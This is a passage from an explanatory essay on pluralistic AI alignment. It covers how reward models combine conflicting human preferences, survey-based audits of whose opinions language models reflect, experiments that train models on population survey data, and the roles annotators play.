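B gets the highest reward, although a majority ranks A first. That makes A a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer head to head. The reward model's best-fitting scores imply that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% would. Three scores can't reproduce the splits for all three pairs. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fit instead preserves each answer's average win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large.

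Some people would defend this result because nobody ranks B last, whereas 45% rank A last. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, one that everybody can accept may be better than one that 55% like best and 45% like least. In this example, B is also the closest to Overton pluralism.

The weaker part of the defence is that B wins only when C is included. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won by 55% to 45%. Including C lets B overtake A because everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% who prefer A claimed to rank B last, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win.

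### Near-duplicate answers

Candidate answers from one model often repeat the same values, and this repetition can change the winner without changing anyone's mind.

In a third country, 60% of adults rank three answers A, B, C, 15% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. The average win rates are 60% for A, 57.5% for B and 32.5% for C, so A wins. The developer then adds a lightly reworded copy of C, which everyone likes exactly as much as the original. A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because 75% of adults prefer B to the copy, while only 40% prefer B to A. B now wins.

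Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near copy of an existing answer barely changes the scores. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model lacks this property and that a weighted version has it. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so a near copy mostly takes weight from the answer it copies. If C and its copy split C's old weight, the averages return to 60% and 57.5%, and A wins again.

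Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones changed the standard reward model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, but hardly changed the weighted model's scores. The test used one prompt and simulated people, and was chosen to show the problem. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice.

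This protection depends on somebody's judgement of how far apart two answers are and what the full range of possible answers looks like. An answer unlike all the others gets a large weight, even if it is merely odd. The weighted method still ranks answers by a form of average win rate, so it does not resolve the dispute between A and B in the second country.

### How much people care

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the annotator cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that reading about the grant costs 80% of users 1 unit of benefit each and gains the other 20% 50 units each. The average gain is

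0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units

but 80% of the choices go against mentioning it.

Even unlimited comparisons can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns comparisons into scores will fail, for some population, to rank the answers by average benefit. They also show that ordinary training gets the ranking right when people's disagreement behaves like random noise of the same kind around every answer. That condition may roughly hold for recipes, but it fails whenever one answer matters enormously to a few people and slightly to everyone else. They don't conclude that a developer should always maximise average benefit, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

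People's inconsistency does offer a clue. Somebody who cares a great deal will choose the same way almost every time, while somebody who is nearly indifferent will choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model and work out how much benefit training can still lose. They assume that each person values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses X over Y with probability

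1 / (1 + e^(−s × (value of X − value of Y)))

The number s, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably choices follow values. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. When s is 5, a person who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. They also assume unlimited data and consider one prompt at a time, so their analysis leaves out any failure to generalise.

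An alignment method's distortion is the average value people would get from the best possible chatbot, divided by the average value they get from the trained one, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.1 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5, and 5 when s is 10. When s is 5, people may get only 40% of the value the best chatbot would give them.

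An example shows where the loss comes from. One special answer is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the other 80%. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the 80% and nothing to the 20%. With s at 5, the minority chooses the special answer over any other 99% of the time, and the majority does so 38% of the time. Its overall win rate is

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

The other answers also win half of their comparisons, so a developer can't identify the special one from the data. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers, a developer who has to guess will almost certainly miss it and get an average value 2.5 times lower. This happens even though the sample matches the population shares exactly and has no sampling error.

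Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the reference model. In the second country, a chatbot trained this way would always give answer A, the Condorcet winner.

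Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 when s is 5, if there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the reference model. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with s. The proof uses an answer that appears in nearly all the comparisons but that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model then learns mainly how the other answers fare against that one, and can rank them badly against each other. The limit prevents the chatbot from giving that answer, so it has to choose among the badly ranked ones. The exponential growth depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model tends to write. Developers who sample candidates from the reference model may avoid the problem, but Gölz and colleagues leave that case open.

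All these figures are worst cases and don't predict the loss for an ordinary population. They also rest on the assumption that one person's 0.8 is worth the same as another's, which choices alone can't establish. In practice, a developer may learn more by collecting extra information from each person than by adding people. Several comparisons from the same annotator can reveal that a small group consistently chooses the special answer. The developer could also ask for ratings, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model directly to people's values does recover the average. But ratings can also be unreliable, as the inconsistent ones in PRISM show.

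### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer can have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, which can hide disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version predicts an average and a spread for each answer, and another predicts the probability of each of several score levels. They tested both on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In the first version, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. A developer who saw such a drop would know that the data combined conflicting standards.

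The researchers also used the distributions to choose more cautiously, by scoring each answer at the lowest 1% of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The cautious version with score levels did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 points lower. Scoring this way protects against answers that some people, or some standards, rate very badly, but it reduces average benefit because a small group's strong objection can give a low score to an answer that everyone else finds useful.

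*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a rule from moral philosophy, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method starts with a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The chatbot then trains on the score of whichever group is currently doing worst.

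A single reward model trained on two simulated groups of equal size correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 judged the finished chatbots' answers by each group's preferences. The MaxMin chatbot beat the original model 60% of the time by the minority's preferences and 58% by the majority's. The chatbot trained on the 10-to-1 data beat it 45% of the time by the minority's preferences and 55% by the majority's.

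These gains depend on the groups wanting compatible things. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. But an answer to the care-home question can't put both duty and the user's needs first. The rule also gives every group equal influence regardless of size, so a group of 1% has as much influence as one of 99%.

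Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change the choices it predicts, because those depend only on the differences between scores. But it can change which group appears to be worst off. Preference data don't determine how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, so the developer has to decide.

Kim and colleagues would instead ideally have the chatbot give each answer as often as people rank it first, which amounts to picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite. Pairwise data can't always reveal those shares. If half of a country ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison is a 50/50 tie. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. The two datasets are identical, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

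The method works around this by finding the largest share of people who could have each answer as their favourite. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A in every comparison, so that group can't be larger than A's lowest win rate. The chatbot gives each answer in proportion to this upper limit. In the second country the limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0% for C, which match the shares of people who rank each answer first. In the tied countries all three limits are 50%, so the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time, which is right for one country and wrong for the other.

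This rule guarantees minority favourites a minimum share and limits what a group can gain by lying. It cannot always choose the Condorcet winner, because Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can do so and also guarantee every group's favourite some share. People also like the results less on average. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, while standard RLHF gave some favourites no share. A version for language models has a setting that moves gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

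A developer can also keep several reward models without merging them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a collection in which, for each pair of answers, the share of reward models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the original 60/40 split, three reward models could score the needs-first answer higher and two the duty-first one. The paper proves that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the number of annotators. The collection preserves disagreement, but it doesn't give a single definite answer, and the developer still needs a way to choose which reward model applies to a given user.

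*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap, as women and over-70s do. The chatbot needs to know which groups a user belongs to, so users give up some privacy. In a test using real people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The improvement requires groups whose members have similar tastes. If membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is the same as before.

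### Which rules need representative data

The second country is a test of how much each rule depends on the sample. There, 55% of adults rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, but a biased sample reverses the two figures. The table assumes no penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the cautious and worst-off-group rules, it also assumes that people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0.

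| Rule | Result with the true shares | Result with the biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Always B | Always B |
| Nash learning | Always A | Always B |
| Cautious choice from a range of scores | Always B | Always B |
| Worst-off group | A 33%, B 67% | A 33%, B 67% |
| Population-proportional | A 55%, B 45% | A 45%, B 55% |
| Mixture of reward models, one picked at random | A 55%, B 45% | A 45%, B 55% |

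The proportional rule and the random mixture depend most on representative data, because the chatbot's answers directly reproduce any error in the sample's shares. A developer who wants distributional pluralism therefore has to do the sampling and weighting.

Standard reward models and Nash learning also depend on the shares, but in this example a sampling error matters only if it changes the winner. The winner changes when the group that ranks A first crosses 50% of the sample for Nash learning, or two-thirds for the standard reward model, so the biased sample makes no difference to the latter. With the usual penalty, sampling errors would also have a gradual effect, as they do in the 60/40 case. Weighting answers to protect against clones doesn't change this, because it corrects the mix of answers, not people.

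The worst-off-group rule needs every group to be present but doesn't need the proportions to be right. A developer who uses it should oversample small groups to measure their preferences well. The cautious rule is similar as long as each group is large enough to affect the part of the range the developer looks at. With a 1% cutoff, for example, the rule could miss a group that makes up 0.5% of the sample.

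The method by Brodkey and colleagues doesn't require the groups' shares either, but its error for a group depends on how many of that group's members are in the data. If the developer samples people in proportion, a guarantee for a group that makes up 2% of the population takes about 50 times as many annotators as an equally precise guarantee for the whole population.

Even these rules require selection within each group to be ignorable. If the panel attracts only carers with light duties, the worst-off-group rule will protect those carers' interests, but the chatbot may still serve carers with the heaviest duties badly.

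## Experiments that train models on population data

In 2023, two research teams gave survey questions to language models and compared the answers with those of real respondents. The answers matched poorly, and several groups have since tried to improve the match by training models on population data.

### Two early audits

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 questions that Pew Research Center had put to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of US survey respondents. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They compared these probabilities with the shares of Americans who had chosen each option, overall and in 60 demographic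 groups.

Their score takes account of the order of the options, so that "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale that would turn one set of shares into the other. For each question,

score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Suppose a survey asks how much responsibility grown children have to care for an ageing parent, and 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "none". If a model always answers "a great deal", 60% of its answers would have to move at least one step to match the survey, 30% at least two and 10% three. The distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 step, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that gives each option a 25% chance scores 0.83, so guessing evenly can beat always giving the most popular answer.

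All 60 demographic groups resembled the country as a whole more closely than any of the nine models did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

OpenAI's models trained with human feedback did worse than its base models, which were trained only on internet text. The table compares a base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, the most recent of the feedback-trained models.

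| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The newer model's answers leaned towards those of liberals and high earners, but they matched even those groups less well than davinci's did, because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its answers expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The model came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates but left out everyone in those groups who disagreed, much as expected from the previous section's arithmetic for training with a weak penalty.

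OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched groups that resembled the annotators OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Those annotators were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that every model matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the annotators caused the pattern, because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like its base models, so feedback training doesn't always have the same effect.

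Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They scored how similar one Anthropic model's answers were to those of people in each country by subtracting the Jensen–Shannon distance from 1. This distance also compares two sets of shares, but it ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

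Most of the people who supplied human feedback for Anthropic's model were North Americans, and their demographics roughly matched the US census. The model's opinions resembled those of Americans more than those of most other nationalities, but its mostly English training text could explain that on its own. The model also failed to reproduce the spread of American opinion. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans had chosen it. So a rough demographic match among annotators didn't preserve the view of a large minority. The test can't isolate the reason, because Anthropic had also trained the model on written principles. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

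Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but could produce a stereotype. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% say it is acceptable. When asked to respond as a Russian, the model answered "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages.

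Developers have long since replaced all of these models, but researchers still study the difference between base models and later versions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (August 2026) compares both kinds with American Trends Panel data and argues that base models are a better starting point for simulations that produce text. It also warns that models can reduce a broad demographic category to a caricature.

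A model can match a population's answers to each survey question and still miss how those answers are related. Suppose half of a country's people put family duty first, and the same half attend religious services. A model could match both figures while treating the two answers as unrelated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore compares correlations between answers, using the World Values Survey and a model trained on posts from demographic groups on Reddit. It notes that the survey's questions contain Western assumptions, so even a perfect match would show only that the model fits that survey.

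### Training on survey answers

A developer can train a model on the shares of survey respondents who chose each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 American groups, plus 133 questions from the General Social Survey for testing. Each training example names a group, such as people in the South, and asks a question. The model assigns a probability to the letter of each answer option, and training reduces the KL divergence between these probabilities and the group's real shares. If a group splits 60/40 on a question, the model is trained to match that split, whereas ordinary preference training pushes it towards the answer with the higher score.

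The researchers trained four base models and tested them on topics and surveys that weren't in the training data. The table gives average Wasserstein distances (lower is better) for two of the models.

| | About 500 Pew questions | 133 General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, told the group | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
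| Llama-3-70B, told the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, the smaller model was barely better than a uniform guess. This makes the higher scores of base models in OpinionQA less impressive, since a model can score well by being uncertain. Training brought all four models closer to the real answers. Suh and colleagues report reductions in distance of up to 46%, although the averages in their main results work out at 32% to 42%. Even the best model was about three times as far from the real answers as a resample of the respondents. On a question with two options, a distance of 0.094 is an error of about 9 percentage points.

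The improvement carried over to groups that weren't in the training data. SubPOP's training set has no separate figures for any age group, but for the four age groups tested, training closed 38% to 55% of the gap between the smaller model's original distance and the human floor. The researchers also checked whether the model was responding to the group's name or just making better guesses for everyone. After training, its predictions for people with one level of education were closer to the answers of people with similar education than to those of people with very different education. The model didn't show this pattern before this training.

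Another method in the same test combines several models, each trained on text from a different community. It chose the wrong top answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a model that was only told which group to represent. But its average distance from the group's full distribution of answers was 0.285, far worse than assigning equal probability to every answer. Predicting a group's most popular answer is a different task from matching its range of opinion, and improving a model at one can make it worse at the other.

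More survey data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07. If that trend continued, reaching the human floor would take roughly 100,000 times as much data as they had, far more than pollsters could supply.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran a similar experiment with a much smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Jo trained it on 70% of the OpinionQA questions and measured how far its answers were from US opinion as a whole. The average distance was 0.22 across all the questions before this training, and 0.13 afterward on questions the model hadn't seen.

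Part of this gain may come from correcting overconfidence. Jo also adjusted the untrained model's temperature, using one setting for every question. This makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer has the highest probability, and it reduced the distance to 0.17. The adjustment therefore achieved more than half of the improvement from training without teaching the model anything about particular opinions.

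In another test, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination improved the match. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on AI and technology companies helped with questions about online dating and social media. Jo attributes these gains to connections between the topics. Reduced overconfidence could also explain some of the improvement, since it would help on any topic, but it wouldn't explain why some pairs of topics gained much more than others.

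Survey training also had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A second model, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but got worse at creative writing. It cut off about one story in three and usually ended jokes before the punchline. Jo suggests it had learned to stop early because answers on the show are only a few words long.

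### Turning survey answers into preference data

Developers usually need comparisons between full answers, which surveys don't contain. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write these comparisons based on responses to the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries. The released data covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

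The researchers first removed survey questions about facts, personal habits and religious belief, leaving 41 groups of questions about how people should behave or what they should value. For each respondent and group of questions, a model received the person's background and survey answers and wrote five requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the person's values and one that went against them. A second step expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. For example, if a woman had said that grown children owe their parents care, the model might write a question in her voice about putting a parent in a care home and mark the answer that prioritized duty as preferred. The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people and 41 groups, with five comparisons for each pairing, make only 410,000.

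The researchers checked whether the written comparisons preserved national differences. A simple statistical model could identify a respondent's country, out of five, 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the written comparisons, compared with 20% by chance. The comparisons also preserved differences between people in the same country well. In a hand check of 50 comparisons, 98% agreed with the respondent's survey answers, though there were mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

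Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested each version with 900 open-ended dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of nine cultural dimensions such as assertiveness and planning for the future. GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each version's average scores with its country's GLOBE scores. Training reduced the average error by amounts ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

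For India, 5,000 comparisons based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while 5,000 based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7.0%.

However, the five models trained with DPO differed much less than the five countries did. On average, two countries' GLOBE scores differed by 0.494 points, and two trained models' scores differed by 0.089, or 18% as much. Training directly on the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, preserved up to 30% of the difference between countries. The data therefore contained national differences that DPO mostly did not transfer to the models.

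The Indian model's error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so its scores must have moved by at least 0.361 on average, four times the typical difference between the trained models. The five models must have shared much of this movement, perhaps because the untrained model's scores were unusual for any of the five countries. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles, such as the Indian model against Japan's, would show how much of each improvement was specific to one country.

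Human raters also favored the PLURAL model over the original. Asked which model's answers were more typical of their country's values, 104 Prolific participants in India, Brazil and Japan chose the PLURAL model 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone, 58%, was not statistically significant. Another 72 participants in India and Brazil compared the PLURAL model with one trained on their country's data from Community Alignment. They chose the PLURAL model 57% of the time, a margin that chance could explain. Each comparison used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference on ordinary prompts could be weaker. In India and Brazil, the participants were mostly young men, and the GLOBE scores came from middle managers.

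Synthetic comparisons can show whether a training method picks up values deliberately put into the data, but PLURAL's comparisons can't show which answers the survey respondents would choose, because the respondents never read them. A person who believes in family duty may still want a chatbot to explain the alternatives, but the model was prompted to take sides, so the data seldom include a balanced answer. Real annotators also care about clarity, length and tone, and these preferences can outweigh their values. An error by the model that wrote the comparisons could affect the data for every respondent from a country in the same way, making 100 people's opinions look more consistent than they are.

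### Who rates and how they rate

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively.

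The researchers trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings. To test the effect of who gave the ratings, they used equal amounts of data from two contrasting groups, such as women and men. They also varied the rating scale, how they handled disagreement, and the training method, which was either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the average. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the size of each difference, averaged across models.

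| Comparison | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | Not tested |
| Every rating or the majority's verdict | 0.084 | Not tested |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

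For toxicity, the choice of raters mattered slightly less than the rating scale and much less than the training method or how disagreement was handled. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the training method. Ali and colleagues emphasise that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters, but most of their evidence concerns toxicity.

These comparisons also exaggerate what a more representative sample would change, because each replaces one group entirely with another. A developer is more likely to change a panel from 60% women to 50%. If the effect is proportional to the mix, that correction would change toxicity by a tenth of 0.035, or 0.0035. The mix could matter more for the care-home question, because carers and everyone else could disagree about it far more than women and men did about these prompts.

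Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, training on the average rating for each answer reduced it by 0.229, and training on the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. A model can therefore gain most of the benefit without training on individual disagreements, provided that the single label reflects how strongly people felt. Training only on the answers on which everyone agreed produced the smallest reduction, 0.039, but it also discarded the 85% of answers that people disagreed about.

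The test is also limited as a measure of representation. The researchers wanted less toxic answers, so its scores can show which technical choices worked better, but not which model best represents its raters. If men consider fewer answers toxic, a model trained on men's ratings may reflect them accurately and still get a worse score from GPT-4o-mini. To find out whether each model suited the group it learned from, the researchers would have had to ask new members of that group to rate its answers.

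### What models contain without new population data

Some information about groups' opinions is already in the text that models learn from. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to extract it without surveying anyone. Their method starts with a base model, a group such as Republicans, and a list of survey questions with random answers. It then changes the answers one at a time, looking for a set in which the model can predict each answer well from all the others. For example, if most of the answers fit a religious conservative, an answer in favour of banning prayer in schools will be hard to predict from the rest, so the method will probably change it. A chatbot then receives the finished set as examples in its prompt and answers new questions on the group's behalf.

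Llama 3.1 70B did as well with invented examples as with real ones. Across 13 countries, it picked each country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with invented examples and 71.2% with real survey answers. For Democrats, Republicans and independents, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers changed some of the invented answers so that the set was just as accurate but less consistent, the model's scores on both tests fell by about eight percentage points.

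On average, real population data did not improve scores on this test. But a chatbot gets full marks for predicting a group's most common answer, so it could ignore a 40% minority without losing any. Llama's training data may also have included information about some of these surveys, since their results were public before it was trained.

The method did badly for some countries, and worst for Nigeria. Mahbub and colleagues then added the real survey answers to four of the questions the model was least certain about, and accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. When they chose the four questions at random, it was 42%. They tried this on only three countries, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a small budget should spend it on groups that rarely appear in the training text, and on the questions where a model's guesses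 about them are least consistent.

### From survey answers to conversation

People usually ask chatbots open-ended questions, such as what to do about their father, and rarely multiple-choice ones. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a match on multiple-choice questions would carry over to conversation, and later work has only partly answered this.

Jo's experiment gives the most direct evidence that training on multiple-choice questions doesn't automatically transfer to open-ended answers. After training the model on OpinionQA, Jo generated 100 answers to each of eight open prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference from the original model's answers. This makes sense, because the training only adjusted the probabilities of letters after a list of options and didn't require the model to use the same probabilities when writing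 a paragraph. But this was one researcher's reading of answers from a very small model, and only a few of the prompts asked for an opinion. A larger model might connect the two tasks.

Survey data can influence a model's open-ended answers if the training data or the prompt presents it as open-ended text. PLURAL turned survey answers into advice, and the models trained on it gave different advice. Mahbub and colleagues used written answers as examples for political questions. An AI judge then scored how well the chatbot's replies represented each party's supporters. The average score was 4.29 out of 5 with examples chosen by the method and 4.44 with real examples. Neither study measured whether the replies expressed different views as often as people hold them, so a model could shift in the right direction on average and still give everyone in a country the same advice.

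A developer could test the transfer by giving one model the care-home question in two forms, as a survey question and as a request for advice from users who describe their situation. In the survey form, the model might give the needs-first option a probability of 60%. The developer would collect 1,000 replies to the requests for advice and have people classify each as needs-first, duty-first or both. If 950 of the replies put needs first, the developer can infer very little from the match on the survey question about the advice that users receive.

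### The missing comparison

The experiments each test a different part of the path from a population to a chatbot's behaviour.

| Study | Source of the opinions | What the model received | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | National surveys | Survey shares | Other survey questions |
| Jo | National surveys | Survey shares | Survey questions and a few open prompts |
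| Agarwal and colleagues | National surveys | Comparisons written by models | Open-ended dilemmas |
| Ali and colleagues | Prolific participants | People's ratings of answers | Open-ended answers |
| Mahbub and colleagues | A base model's guesses | Examples in a prompt | Survey questions, pairs of answers and open-ended answers |

The studies with well-drawn samples used survey answers, and the study with human ratings of chatbot answers used volunteers from an online panel. None of them had a well-drawn sample of people judge chatbot answers, then trained a model on those judgments and tested it in conversation. None of the experiments in earlier sections did this either. PAIR simulated its annotators, Community Alignment's steering test used an AI judge in place of people, and Sana and colleagues reweighted volunteers from PRISM.

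To find out what a representative sample adds, researchers would have to run the same training process twice, once with a probability sample and once with a convenience sample. Both groups would judge the same prompts and candidate answers, equally often and in the same interface. The reward model, reference model and penalty would also be the same. A third model, trained on the convenience sample with demographic weights, would show whether a developer could get the same benefit for less money.

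Two models can differ by chance even when their training data came from the same kind of sample, as may have happened with the single panel that Sana and colleagues drew. Researchers comparing two kinds of sample would therefore need to draw several independent samples of each kind, train a model several times on each sample, and check that the models differ more between the two kinds than within each kind.

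The researchers would then need a fresh probability sample to judge the finished chatbots, with enough members of small groups to report their results separately. If volunteers from the same online panel judged the answers, the chatbot trained on the convenience sample would have an unfair advantage. Some prompts should be ones on which the two samples are likely to disagree. In the care-home case, 68% of the convenience sample and 60% of the public support the needs-first answer. Even if each chatbot reproduced its own figure perfectly, the researchers would need about 560 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on that one prompt.

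The probability sample would also have nonresponse, since only a few percent of people invited to such surveys now take part. The researchers could pay participants more and follow up with people who didn't reply, then compare the choices of early and late participants. If late participants favoured duty-first answers more often, the probability sample would probably still be missing some people who hold that view.

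## When a population's views should decide a model's behaviour

Even if researchers ran this comparison and found that a probability sample does produce a chatbot whose answers match the public's views, the developer would still have to decide whether the answers should match. Few people would want an opinion poll to set a drug's dose, but many would object if a few employees of one company decided how a chatbot talks about abortion.

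### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether annotators' views should decide a model's behaviour depends on the annotators' role. They may extend the designers' judgment, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of a public. Developers seldom state which role they want annotators to play.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgment try to answer as the designers would if the designers had time to judge every item. OpenAI used annotators this way in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A representative sample would suit this role poorly, because a typical member of the public probably agrees with the designers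 less often than someone they picked. Extending the designers' judgment suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in its chatbot's tone.

When a pharmacist checks a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, the question is factual, so expertise matters more than resemblance to the population. Asking more people helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, which is the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. Suppose 101 people choose independently between two doses. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, perhaps because the wrong dose sounds safer, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A representative sample of laypeople could therefore be almost certain to choose the wrong dose. A varied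 group can still help judge whether an answer would cause harm, because people in different situations notice different harms. The group needs to include people from those situations, but not in the same proportions as the population.

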